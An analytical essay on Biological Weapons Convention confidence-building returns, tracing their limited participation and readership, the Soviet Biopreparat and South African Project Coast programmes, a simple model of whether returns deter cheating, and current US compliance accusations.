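None of these complaints is new. Shearer and colleagues trace four weaknesses back to studies by Marie Chevrier (1998) and by Hunger and Dingli (2011): low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and restricted access. They also cite Isla (2007) on long-standing problems with participation, and Lentzos (2011) on how little the forms have changed as biology has advanced. Chevrier wrote that many parties "have not devoted sufficient resources to recurring and timely completion"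 of their returns. Participation has clearly improved since then, but it's much harder to tell whether accuracy has, because measuring it would require an independent list of each country's laboratories and programmes to compare with its return.

In the introduction to its study, before presenting any interview results, the Johns Hopkins team writes that the returns "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. The interviewees were more positive, and generally thought that the returns contribute to their purpose despite serious obstacles.

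Delegates pointed out in August 2025 that asking for more detail might make the returns more useful but also reduce their number, CBW Events reports. Shorter forms would make each return less useful. Interviewees suggested some items that could be cut, because outbreak reports and scientific papers now appear online long before the annual return does. Changes to the system are still under negotiation, and the next session is due in December 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

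### Returns the public can't see

About 65% of the returns filed by mid-August 2025 were open only to other parties. Journalists and academics could read the remaining returns, roughly 36, which came from fewer than a fifth of the parties. Feakes put the usual split at around 60% restricted and 40% public, but Shearer and colleagues found that only 31 of the 104 returns for 2023 (30%) were public.

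Many returns are restricted, in some cases perhaps because they contain sensitive information. However, several interviewees pointed out that the governments restricting them report similar or more sensitive information to other international bodies. Some states may not know that their returns are restricted, perhaps because an official chose that setting years ago and nobody has looked at it since. Multiple delegations suggested letting a state restrict individual parts of a return and publish the rest.

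Restricting returns makes them harder to read, even for governments entitled to see them. Most states file in English but some use other languages, and one interviewee recalled estimates of about $1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. The machine translation that the ISU announced for the website in 2023 was to work only on public returns, because it relies on third-party software. A diplomat who couldn't read the language of a restricted return would have to get it translated some other way.

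Some interviewees similarly doubted that there were enough returns to train an artificial intelligence system to spot changes from one year to the next. That objection is weaker now that general-purpose language models can compare documents without special training. But governments may still refuse to give restricted returns to an outside company.

### Who reads them

At the Geneva workshop, the ISU also asked the contact points whether they looked at other states' returns. According to Feakes's summary, 29% never did, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% regularly did.

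If all 60 or so officials answered this question, about four were regular readers. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 16%. This sample was far from random, and Feakes himself said it was not necessarily representative. The officials had come to a workshop about the Convention and then chosen to answer, so they were probably keener than most. They may also have exaggerated a little how often they read returns, since they were answering in front of the people who run the exchange. The real figures could therefore be lower. But a contact point's job is to compile a return, and the people who study foreign ones may work in a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. The poll is decent evidence that most of the officials who write returns seldom read anyone else's, but it can't show how often governments as a whole do.

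The Johns Hopkins interviews give a better idea of how serious readers work. In 23 of the 37 interviews, at least one person had experience of reviewing returns. The team had looked for experts, so this proportion is much higher than one would expect among officials generally. Interviewees said that even rich governments can't read every return. Governments that do read them choose those from neighbours, states with similar laboratories or interests, and states they already suspect. Some go straight to one form, such as the one on past weapons programmes.

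Selective reading makes the poll's figures less alarming. If several intelligence services study the return of a state with a bad reputation, it hardly matters that an official in a small health ministry does not. Selective reading works least well for a state that nobody suspects, because its return may go unread for years and any contradiction in it would go unnoticed.

Access to the returns is also limited. By August 2025 the ISU's electronic platform had more than 440 registered users from 126 parties. The other third of the membership had no registered users, so they could not open restricted returns there. Outside researchers do some analysis, but only of what states choose to publish.

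When a reader finds something odd in a return, there is no routine way to ask about it. Some interviewees thought consultation under Article V was too formal, and possibly confrontational, for a query about a laboratory missing from a return. A few delegations said they had raised questions privately with another government. This can clear up a misunderstanding, but the answer doesn't reach other states that may have noticed the same thing. Those who wanted a regular process thought it should be friendly and well short of an audit, because they feared states would otherwise stop filing.

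In the ISU's poll, 77% of those who answered saw value in discussing the returns together. The parties' annual meeting would be an obvious place to begin, but it has not properly discussed even the ISU's annual report since the 2022 Review Conference, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) explains. Russia had objected to the arrangements for observers, which kept the parties from adopting rules of procedure and so from holding a substantive meeting. In December 2025 they again failed to hold one. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 119 delegations and a three-day schedule. The chair drew attention to the ISU's report, but the delegates could not agree on a programme of work, and the meeting closed on its first day.

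For now, the government that files a return may get the most out of it, and it can benefit even if no foreign government reads the return. Many delegations told the Johns Hopkins team that collecting the information had taught them about their own country's laboratories and introduced them to colleagues in other ministries. Some found gaps in their laws. CBW Events makes a similar point about ministries that share responsibility for the Convention but don't normally talk to each other about it. Poorer countries also use the exchange to look for scientific partners, and donors can use it to find countries that need help.

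## The Soviet programme behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Most of the programme's records remain closed in Russia. The fullest history is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme and dozens of other people, and learned far more from them than from declassified files, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Outsiders' knowledge of the programme therefore rests largely on testimony, some of it second-hand.

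### A decision older than the returns

Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928. According to Hurst Publishers' summary of *Stalin's Secret Weapon*, Anthony Rimmington drew on declassified British intelligence reports and concluded that the early programme easily outstripped those of the major Western powers. By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered ending it.

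Soviet leaders enlarged their biological weapons programme while their diplomats were negotiating the ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to the US Congress, says the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* dates the decree behind Biopreparat to 1973. The disagreement matters little to the history of the returns, which began much later. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in March 1975. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Moscow submitted its first return on 13 October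 1987, almost sixteen years after the Central Committee's decision.

The Soviet decision to start the programme came long before the returns, so they can't have discouraged it. The Soviet case can show whether filing led the leaders to stop an existing programme and whether the returns helped other governments to find it. The harder question for deterrence is whether a state without a programme would start one if it knew it would have to file every year, and the Soviet case can't answer that.

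### Three ministries and a civilian front

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large test range on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of the sites, and Biopreparat ran others.

The Ministry of Defence directed the programme through the 15th Directorate of the General Staff. The ministry had its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, held the stockpiles and ran the main peacetime factories. NTI estimates that the ministry employed about 15,000 people on this work at a dozen or more installations, and that the Ministry of Agriculture employed about 10,000 on weapons against crops and livestock.

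The Ministry of Health's share of the programme is harder to measure. The ministry ran a large network of anti-plague institutes, whose public job was to control dangerous infections native to the Soviet Union and keep foreign ones out. The institutes also researched protection against biological attack, and some reportedly supplied materials to the weapons institutes. Outsiders had no reason to be suspicious if an anti-plague institute kept plague bacteria, because its public work explained them.

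Biopreparat nominally belonged to the civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industry and made a wide range of ordinary products. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, bases its account of Biopreparat's management mainly on a 1992 Russian newspaper investigation. The first head was a general, V. I. Ogarkov, and people in the system called the organisation by his name. In 1991 about 150 managers ran it, all officers on loan who had worked at the Ministry of Defence's biological facilities. The Ministry of Defence was also the customer for Biopreparat's secret work.

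Some of Biopreparat's enterprises had nothing to do with weapons, and the newspaper alleged that they served as cover. The organisation also kept equipment for wartime production in idle workshops, usually inside working biochemical plants.

The programme had different cover stories for the public and for employees. The public heard that an institute did civilian research, while many employees who knew of a military connection believed that the work was defensive. Knowing about the offensive programme required a special "F" clearance, which Zilinskas describes as stricter than the one for nuclear weapons. According to NTI, Biopreparat's civilian identity also let its scientists deal with Western colleagues without much suspicion.

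Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000 people, about half of NTI's figure. Russian officials gave much lower numbers.

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Sites | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Valentin Yevstigneyev, 1992 | Scientists then doing the research | Not given | 400 |
| Russia's return of 1993 | Facilities that Russia listed | 12 | At least 6,000 |
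| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1994 | Facilities in the programme | 20 | 6,500 to 25,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Military and civilian laboratories at the peak | 20 to 30 | 25,000 to 32,000 |
| Leitenberg | All sites after 1972, except the test range | 40 to 50 | Not given |
| NTI | The whole complex at its height | Dozens | About 65,000 |

These figures partly measure different things. NTI's total includes 30,000 to 40,000 people at Biopreparat, many of whom presumably made ordinary medicines. In 1996 Leitenberg could find no information on what proportion of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons. He also thought the American estimate of 6,500 to 25,000 was so wide that the analysts probably knew little about what each facility did. The highest totals are best read as counts of all staff, and therefore as upper limits on the number of weapons workers. Leitenberg still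 judged the Soviet research effort to be at least ten times the size of the American one when the latter peaked in the late 1960s.

### How much the West knew

Foreign governments detected the programme but badly underestimated its size. An American intelligence assessment from 1963, quoted by Leitenberg, described active Soviet research but reported no mass-production plant and no evidence of stockpiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence on the subject as meagre and often dubious for the 1970s and only a little better for the 1980s. Even so, American and British agencies had identified several military installations as possible weapons sites, including the compound in Sverdlovsk.

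The anthrax outbreak there in 1979 infected at least 77 people and killed 66 to 68. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials believed that the germs had escaped into the air from the military laboratory, because the victims were downwind of it and satellites had spotted a clean-up, according to the 1987 Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*.

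The United States repeatedly raised the outbreak with the Soviet Union, whose diplomats replied that the questions were harming the Convention and détente. The dispute was public by March 1980, when the Daily Telegraph published an article headlined "Russians Pressed on Germ War", listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. From 1984, the US government's annual arms control reports stated that the Soviet Union was violating the Convention. Any government that read the first Soviet return in 1987 could therefore have known that the United States had for years been accusing the Soviet Union of cheating.

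But not all the accusations were reliable. The Pentagon claimed in 1987 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had killed "hundreds" and infected "a thousand or more", several times the number investigators later established. Washington had also accused Moscow of using fungal toxins, known as Yellow Rain, in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Nobody has publicly substantiated that charge, and there are strong indications the substance was bee droppings, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*. A neutral government couldn't easily tell which American claims to believe. The debate over Sverdlovsk continued until 1992, when Russia let in a team of Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson. They interviewed survivors, studied the data and concluded that the spores had come from the military facility.

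Soviet authorities had more success hiding a smaller outbreak, of smallpox, at Aralsk in Kazakhstan. It reportedly followed an open-air weapons test on the Aral Sea island in 1971 (1972 in Zilinskas's account). Health officials kept the outbreak secret, and Western intelligence apparently never noticed it. Concealment was much harder in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city.

Western governments knew least about the programme's scale. American intelligence had identified nine facilities before a classified 1992 report raised the number of known and suspected sites to 16. The count soon reached 20. If Leitenberg's later total of 40 to 50 is right, the original nine were about a fifth of the network.

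Foreign suspicion also failed to stop the work. After the Sverdlovsk accident, Soviet officials closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. They may have feared another leak near a big city more than they feared American questions.

### What Moscow declared from 1987

The first Soviet return listed about 20 laboratories equipped for work on very dangerous organisms, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper counted four of them as military, while Leitenberg names five military laboratories, at Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. The Leningrad laboratory belonged to an institute for military medicine and the other four to an institute for microbiology, which may explain the difference.

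This was more than Moscow had previously been willing to say. It acknowledged that its armed forces ran laboratories capable of working with biological warfare agents, and it listed Sverdlovsk among them. But it did not include anthrax among the organisms studied at Sverdlovsk or the other military laboratories. American officials told the newspaper that they found the omission suspicious. The outbreak had already given them a reason to look for anthrax in the Sverdlovsk entry, and without it a reader would probably have missed the omission.

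The returns also covered some of the civilian network. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet return of 1989 and the defector Vladimir Pasechnik's disclosures that year together exposed a second system of laboratories, under nominally civilian agencies. It included large institutes at Obolensk and Koltsovo. Leitenberg does not specify which details came from the return and which from Pasechnik, but a return alone would not have revealed what the laboratories were for.

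The Soviet government presented its military research as defensive throughout these years. Until 1991 the declaration forms did not cover biodefence or past weapons work, so a state could hide an offensive programme largely by leaving it out. The clearest falsehood came in a speech at the 1986 Review Conference, when the Soviet ambassador said that his country had no biological weapons and did no research or development to produce or improve them.

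In November 1986, two months after that conference, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, was discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems". Soviet leaders were preparing for a treaty on chemical weapons, which they expected to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants, and were not responding to the new returns. They considered destroying the biological stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme, but the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989.

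### Pasechnik and Alibek

Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, in October according to Leitenberg, though Zilinskas gives March. Western agencies had suspected particular military sites, but they learned from him about the programme's civilian side and realised that they had greatly underestimated the violation.

In the spring of 1990, the British and American governments asked Moscow to end the programme, hoping at first to settle the matter quietly. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their ministers and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times, according to Leitenberg. The United States also accused the Soviet Union publicly in its 1990 compliance report and at the 1991 Review Conference.

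President Mikhail Gorbachev denied that a programme existed, but Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that researchers obtained in 2006 that Gorbachev certainly knew about it. In his 1996 paper, Leitenberg had allowed that Gorbachev might have suggested closing it, and NTI writes that the military reportedly thwarted Gorbachev's attempts to do so. These accounts are compatible, since Gorbachev could have tried to end the programme privately while denying it abroad. Leitenberg also says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, so he may have known that the programme existed without knowing its full extent.

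Ken Alibek, then a senior Biopreparat official named Kanatjan Alibekov, later described how Moscow prepared one of its denials. Biopreparat and the state commission for military industry wrote the reply to the British and American complaint, and Alibek took it to the Foreign Ministry. By Alibek's account, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, said he knew that none of it was true. In late 1992 the ministry still claimed not to know about Biopreparat's operations, but if Alibek remembered the meeting correctly, at least one senior diplomat had known that the reply was false.

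Pasechnik's defection also warned the programme's managers. The Russian newspaper investigation reported that they emptied the idle workshops, destroyed some of the special equipment and stored some of it elsewhere. They allegedly destroyed documents too. Later inspectors would have had less to find.

Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy director and knew far more about the organisation than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. According to NTI, much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme came from his long debriefing. He also told the Americans that the new Russian government was keeping parts of the programme going. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek says that nearly every important state institution took part, including the Academy of Sciences and the KGB.

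Other testimony and the later histories support that general picture, but some of Alibek's claims are weaker. For example, outside experts have challenged his belief that the Red Army used a biological weapon against the Germans at Stalingrad and accidentally started an epidemic among its own troops. Neither defector could fully describe the military side. Zilinskas points out that such testimony covers only the ostensibly civilian work, and that the larger part of the programme, under the Ministry of Defence, remains unknown to outsiders.

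### Russia's Form F of 1992

President Boris Yeltsin made the first public admission in January 1992, just before a visit to Washington. He spoke of "a lag in implementing" the Convention, which understated about seventeen years of violation. In April he issued a decree against any work that breached the treaty. The newspaper Izvestiya concluded, in a headline recorded in CBW Events, that such work must have been under way and that "We Were Deceived".

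Russia also filed the new Form F that year and declared past offensive activities. The return was unchecked, but Russia admitted the cheating in it because Britain and the United States already had Pasechnik's account and had spent two years pressing Moscow with it.

The admission was also incomplete. According to Leitenberg, American officials complained that the 1992 submission disclosed less in some respects than the Soviet return of 1988. They must have been comparing other parts of the returns, since Form F did not exist in 1988. Russia added nothing to its account of past offensive work when it filed again in 1994, and it had still not given a full account more than twenty years after the first Form F. A deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said in September 1992 that the post-war programme had run since 1946. Form F covers the period from that year, but the Soviet programme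 had begun eighteen years earlier.

Other Russian officials contradicted the admission or narrowed it. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of ending the programme, said that remnants of offensive work had lasted until about 1991 but that there had never been stockpiles, because biological weapons don't keep for long. A directorate of the General Staff claimed that all work had stopped in 1975. The US government stated in January 1993 that the programme had included production and stockpiling and had broken the treaty until at least March 1992. By 2012 the official Russian position was that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme, which contradicts Russia's Form F.

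### The trilateral visits

Western experts first visited Soviet sites in 1991. Their hosts denied everything and, after a return visit to American facilities, accused the United States of continuing its own weapons work. Soon after Yeltsin's decree, further defectors gave Britain and the United States evidence that the programme was continuing.

In September 1992 the three governments signed a joint statement in Moscow, usually called the trilateral agreement. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed the test site. It also said that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30%. Leitenberg notes that this fell short of what Yeltsin and his adviser had promised in February, which was a complete halt with no budget. The three countries agreed to open non-military sites to one another's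 experts, with few restrictions on timing or access, and Russia agreed to allow access to its military facilities as well.

The visits of 1993 and 1994 gave Western governments more reason for suspicion. American officials told the Washington Post that the visitors had found "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" and links to the Russian military. The Sunday Times reported in 1994 that, according to a defector, every site open to visitors had a convincing story about converting to vaccine work, while secret work went on in rooms they never saw. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is a newspaper's version of what one man told British intelligence. But the visitors could not have disproved the defector's claim without seeing the rest of each site.

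Because the visits were reciprocal, Russian experts also went to American drug companies. In April 1994 Radio Moscow claimed that one of them, Pfizer, was producing biological weapons. Leitenberg considers this disinformation, copied from the charges Western visitors had made against Russian laboratories. Russian officials later cited the supposed standby capacity of American drug plants as a reason to delay access to their own military sites.

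The main obstacle was access to the military sites. Russian negotiators wanted to settle definitions and rules before any visit, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to visits that August, but they had still not taken place a year later. The trilateral process ended in 1996, and Western experts never gained access to the main military institutes.

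Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who in his view caused the talks to fail. NTI also mentions competing political issues and problems caused by the visits themselves. The missed date in 1995 fits Leitenberg's account better, since Russia had by then agreed to the visits. Yeltsin's government's failure to deliver them is not surprising, because many of the officers who had managed the Soviet programme now controlled Russian biodefence and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. These officers had the most to hide, and they could decide what visitors saw.

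Western experts had more success at Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture. American and European programmes paid former weapons scientists there to do civilian research, which gave foreign partners regular access to the laboratories. By 2014 Leitenberg thought those sites were doing legitimate work, but the three main military institutes were still closed to outsiders.

### Why Moscow thought it could cheat

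The most direct explanation comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who advised Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko during the treaty negotiations and later defected to the United States. In his 1985 memoir, which Leitenberg quotes, he says that the military opposed any agreement, while Gromyko wanted one for propaganda purposes. The military's answer was to sign anyway, because "without international controls, who would know anyway?" Shevchenko published this seven years before Moscow, under Yeltsin, admitted anything, so he did not shape his account to fit that admission. But he was a defector reporting a conversation from memory, and no public Soviet document confirms it. Some of the British and American officials who worked on the trilateral process also had the impression that the Soviets had assumed for two decades that they could get away with violating the treaty.

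Secrecy also made the risk seem manageable. Leitenberg's anonymous interviewees thought that perhaps a dozen generals and colonels on the General Staff knew about the programme. That is a small number of people to keep quiet, though many more at the institutes knew parts of the truth.

KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about these briefings had attended them, and some found them crude. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials knew President Nixon had ended the American programme, but did not necessarily pass this on. American openness had done little to persuade Soviet leaders, at least in public. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories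 that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had itself encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended that summer. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet beliefs. In his 2014 statement Leitenberg concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision, because no official he interviewed thought it had and the Central Committee documents never mention it. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence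 about a decision made in 1971.

Soviet scientists had their own reasons to support the expansion, since the country had fallen far behind in genetics and military money was the quickest way to catch up. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist with access to the party leadership, reportedly wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue for weapons based on the new biotechnology. Pasechnik told Western researchers about this memorandum, but he knew its contents only from friends at the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov also supposedly said that nobody in the party would pay for ten medicines but that one weapon would get full support. Zilinskas can't tell whether the remark is genuine, though most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov's influence was decisive.

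None of this explains very well why the programme lasted so long. Inertia played a part, since Soviet law forbade factory managers to sell or convert production lines that the state reserved for wartime. One American official said in 1995 that "it was easier for them to keep going than to change". Leitenberg doubted in 1996 that inertia could account for twenty years of violation. He concluded that the General Staff must have seen some strategic advantage in biological weapons, but he could not explain why it kept them while giving up missiles and tens of thousands of tanks.

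## Whether the returns deterred cheating

The official aim of the returns is to reduce suspicion, but they might also deter some governments from cheating. The argument for this has four steps. First, a government considering a secret weapons programme weighs what it would gain against what it would lose if others found out. Second, returns make discovery more likely, because the government must either declare its laboratories or file false statements, in which somebody may notice a contradiction. Third, discovery would harm the government. Fourth, the extra risk is large enough to change the government's mind. This last step is easy to overlook, since returns could occasionally help to expose a cheat without ever changing a government's decision.

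### How much extra risk it takes

Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if somebody does, both compared with obeying the treaty. If the chance of exposure is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. This is above zero, so cheating pays, as long as

p < G / (G + L)

If L is three times G, the threshold is a 25% chance of exposure. Returns that raise the chance from 10% to 12% still leave cheating worthwhile, but returns that raise it from 24% to 26% do not.

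How well the returns deter cheating therefore depends on what else might expose it. If spies, journalists and scientists who talk already bring the chance of exposure close to the level needed to deter it, even a small contribution from the returns could matter. If there is nothing else, the returns have to provide almost all the deterrence. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends a "deterrence–cost matrix" for choosing between verification measures. A matrix that scored each measure separately would not capture this, because a cheap measure that deters nobody by itself may be well worth having alongside inspections.

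Deterrence depends on the chance of exposure over the programme's whole life. A cheating state with a 2% risk of exposure each year has an 18% risk over ten years. At 3% a year, the ten-year risk is 26%, which is over the threshold. This is probably the best argument for an annual exchange, since one extra percentage point a year doesn't sound like much to ask. But it holds only if each return brings a new risk, and a state that ticks "Nothing new to declare" every April runs little risk by doing so.

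The threshold also varies between governments. Some leaders may think the weapon could save them from defeat, and may already face sanctions for other reasons. For them G might be three times L, and they would cheat unless they thought exposure was more than 75% likely. Probably no form would persuade them of that. Leaders also act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong.

### Stopping a programme that already exists

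According to the diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, Soviet officers thought about the risk of exposure before their country signed the Convention, which supports the idea that governments weigh that risk. But the treaty they were considering had no checks, and the returns were not introduced until years later.

The Soviet case tests whether filing leads a government to end a programme it already has, and the result is discouraging. The violation continued for more than four years after the first Soviet return, and a defection and the prospect of chemical weapons inspectors each had more visible effect than the returns did. According to NTI, the officers in charge increasingly shielded the programme from scrutiny within their own government as British and American pressure grew. The deterrence argument does not account for the fact that a cheat who fears exposure can respond by hiding the violation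 better.

Persuading a government to stop a programme is also harder than deterring it from starting one, because the old violation may still be exposed afterwards. If the chance of exposure is 26% when a government carries on and 20% when it stops, stopping removes only six points of risk and gives up the whole gain. On these figures, the loss from exposure (L) would have to be more than about twelve times the gain (G) to make stopping the better choice, whereas a loss of three times G would have been enough to deter the government from starting. The failure of the returns in Moscow is therefore weak evidence about their effect on a government that has not yet begun a programme.

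### South Africa's return

South Africa also ran a secret chemical and biological warfare programme while it was a party to the Convention. The apartheid government began Project Coast in 1981 and officially ended it in 1995. Front companies did the research, with Roodeplaat Research Laboratories handling the biological part. Gould and Folb's history *Project Coast* (2002), published by UNIDIR, draws on official documents, court testimony and interviews with the scientists. Gould and Folb conclude that the programme broke the Convention and that its products were mainly for assassination and crowd control.

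Project Coast was already six years old when the exchange began, so it can't show whether returns prevent a programme from starting either. South Africa's leaders would have been hard to deter anyway, because they believed they were fighting a total war for the survival of the state, and the country was already under sanctions. But the case is a good test of another claim, that a false statement on file gives other governments something specific to complain about.

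South Africa submitted a return in 1993. On 11 April 1994, four days before the next one was due, the American and British ambassadors took their concerns to President F. W. de Klerk. The American ambassador, Princeton Lyman, later gave two reasons for the meeting. The two governments feared that knowledge from Project Coast would reach other countries, particularly Libya. They also warned that South Africa's return should not underplay the programme's offensive side, because that would damage the Convention. Notes by General Daniel Knobel, the military's Surgeon-General and the programme's manager, confirm that the ambassadors had reservations about the 1993 return.

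The return was one of two stated grounds for the protest, but it probably would not have been enough by itself. The fear about Libya was more urgent. Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran Project Coast from day to day, had been travelling there since 1993, and Western governments worried that he was passing on what he knew. Two business associates later testified that his dealings there were not military. South Africa was also about to hold its first democratic election, and the governments wanted to be sure that Nelson Mandela, the likely winner, knew about the programme.

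The ambassadors could object to the return only because their governments already had information from elsewhere. How much they had is uncertain. Knobel wrote in his notes that the ambassadors said they were fully aware of the programme's contents, but that their experts had no real information until Basson briefed them for three days. Knobel had reasons to play down what foreigners had discovered, though he may have been right. Gould and Folb found signs that American intelligence agencies had access to information about Project Coast and that the US government did not act on it. They could not establish whether this was tacit support or a failure to pass the information on. Either way, the cheat was safe as long as nobody acted, so the chance of exposure in the formula has to include the chance that whoever finds out will act on the information.

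This leverage did get the two governments a hearing. They asked for expert briefings, confirmation that the programme had ended, a public statement and an investigation of alleged abuses. De Klerk agreed to inform Mandela but put off the 1994 return until the new government was in office. South African officials firmly opposed admitting to offensive work, which they said had taken place without proper authority.

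In January 1995 the two governments approached South Africa again. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, attended the meetings and told Gould and Folb that the purpose was to obtain a credible return. He said nobody asked about the programme or commented on it. Lyman remembered Basson's travels as the hardest subject. Pearson's account suggests why a return can be useful to diplomats. They could ask Mandela's government to correct a form without accusing it of anything or revealing their sources.

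However, South Africa did not correct the form. Its next Form F described a "defensive" programme that ran from 1987 to 1992, although the programme's own documents dated it from 1983 to 1994. The form cited a biological threat to South African troops in Angola, for which Gould and Folb found no evidence, and omitted both Roodeplaat and the work on killing individuals. South Africa kept to this account in its returns from 1996 to 2000, even after its Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on the programme in 1998.

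Rappert and Gould went through documents from the Convention's meetings between 2007 and 2012 and found that other governments had hardly mentioned the uncorrected return. Their interviewees guessed that between 1% and 10% of delegates knew about the programme. Delegates who knew had reasons to keep quiet, since anyone who criticises another state's return risks being accused of playing politics. Some officials doubted that a programme aimed at the government's own opponents counted as "offensive" under the Convention.

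Rappert and Gould considered challenging South Africa publicly but decided against it, partly because other states might respond by declaring less. Their later article, *Verification and Transparency*, argues that openness about Project Coast was not the main source of other countries' confidence in South Africa. If so, an inaccurate return could do little to damage that confidence, and the penalty for filing one was close to zero.

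Most of what the public knows about Project Coast came to light through a drug arrest rather than the returns. In 1997 narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, and trunks full of project documents then turned up at an associate's home. The consequences for him were mixed. The military had dismissed him in 1993 but immediately rehired him for a year to finish remaining work. In 1995 it took him back, at American and British urging, to keep him under control. In 2002 a judge acquitted him of every charge.

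South African leaders did change course once in response to a treaty and, like the Politburo in 1986, they were responding to the chemical one. In January 1993, a week before South Africa signed the new Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, the defence minister ordered that work on incapacitating chemicals stop and that the stocks be destroyed. At the same meeting, officials decided not to declare their work on CR, a powerful tear gas. This is only weak evidence that inspections matter more than returns, because the minister could equally have wanted to comply with a new legal ban, and no independent observer confirmed what became of the chemicals.

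### Which states stand accused now

The US State Department (2025) publishes the most detailed current accusations in its annual report on arms control compliance, which covers 2024. It judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and says that activities in China and Iran raise concerns.

| Country | American finding | What the State Department says about its returns |
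|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, built on the Soviet one | Files annually, with "nothing new to declare" on biodefence; incomplete and misleading on the Soviet past |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national programme | Filed once, in 1990, with nothing to report |
| China | Past research on toxins raises concerns; no proof that it dismantled an earlier programme | Has filed every year since 1989, without mentioning the earlier programme or its research on marine toxins |
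| Iran | Keeps the option of turning civilian research to weapons | Has filed twice since 2011, in 2016 and 2021, both times incompletely |

These are one government's conclusions, and the public report includes little of the evidence behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* makes this complaint about the 2020 edition. The list also depends on what the US government chooses to publish. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared the 2018 and 2019 editions and found that the 2018 edition covered only Russia under the Convention. North Korea presumably did not start its programme between the two editions, since the State Department says it has had its capabilities since at least the 1960s.

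The State Department writes that Russia has never revealed the existence of any of its defence ministry's sites in its returns. But the Soviet return of 1987 listed several military laboratories. Leitenberg names Zagorsk among them, the site whose renovation the State Department now finds worrying. The department may mean only the returns Russia has filed since the Soviet Union broke up. The department's report is also more tentative about Iran than a summary suggests. The department concedes that Iran's lawful research is hard to tell from prohibited work, and that nobody knows whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep the weapons option open.

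Russia has also made accusations, claiming since 2022 that the United States funded work on biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, which Ukraine denies. In November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up an investigation, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The UN had said in March 2022 that it had no information about violations by either country. Kommersant adds that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, released material on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Such research does not prove weapons work. But a neutral government that sees both sides accuse each other may believe neither, in which case exposure does less damage to a country that really is cheating.

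If the American judgments are right, one of the two states now cheating files every year and the other has not filed for more than three decades. Neither seems to have faced serious consequences. The United States imposed sanctions in 2024 on Russian organizations that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, but it held no talks with Russia that year about breaches of the Convention. More sanctions would add little to those Russia already faces over Ukraine.

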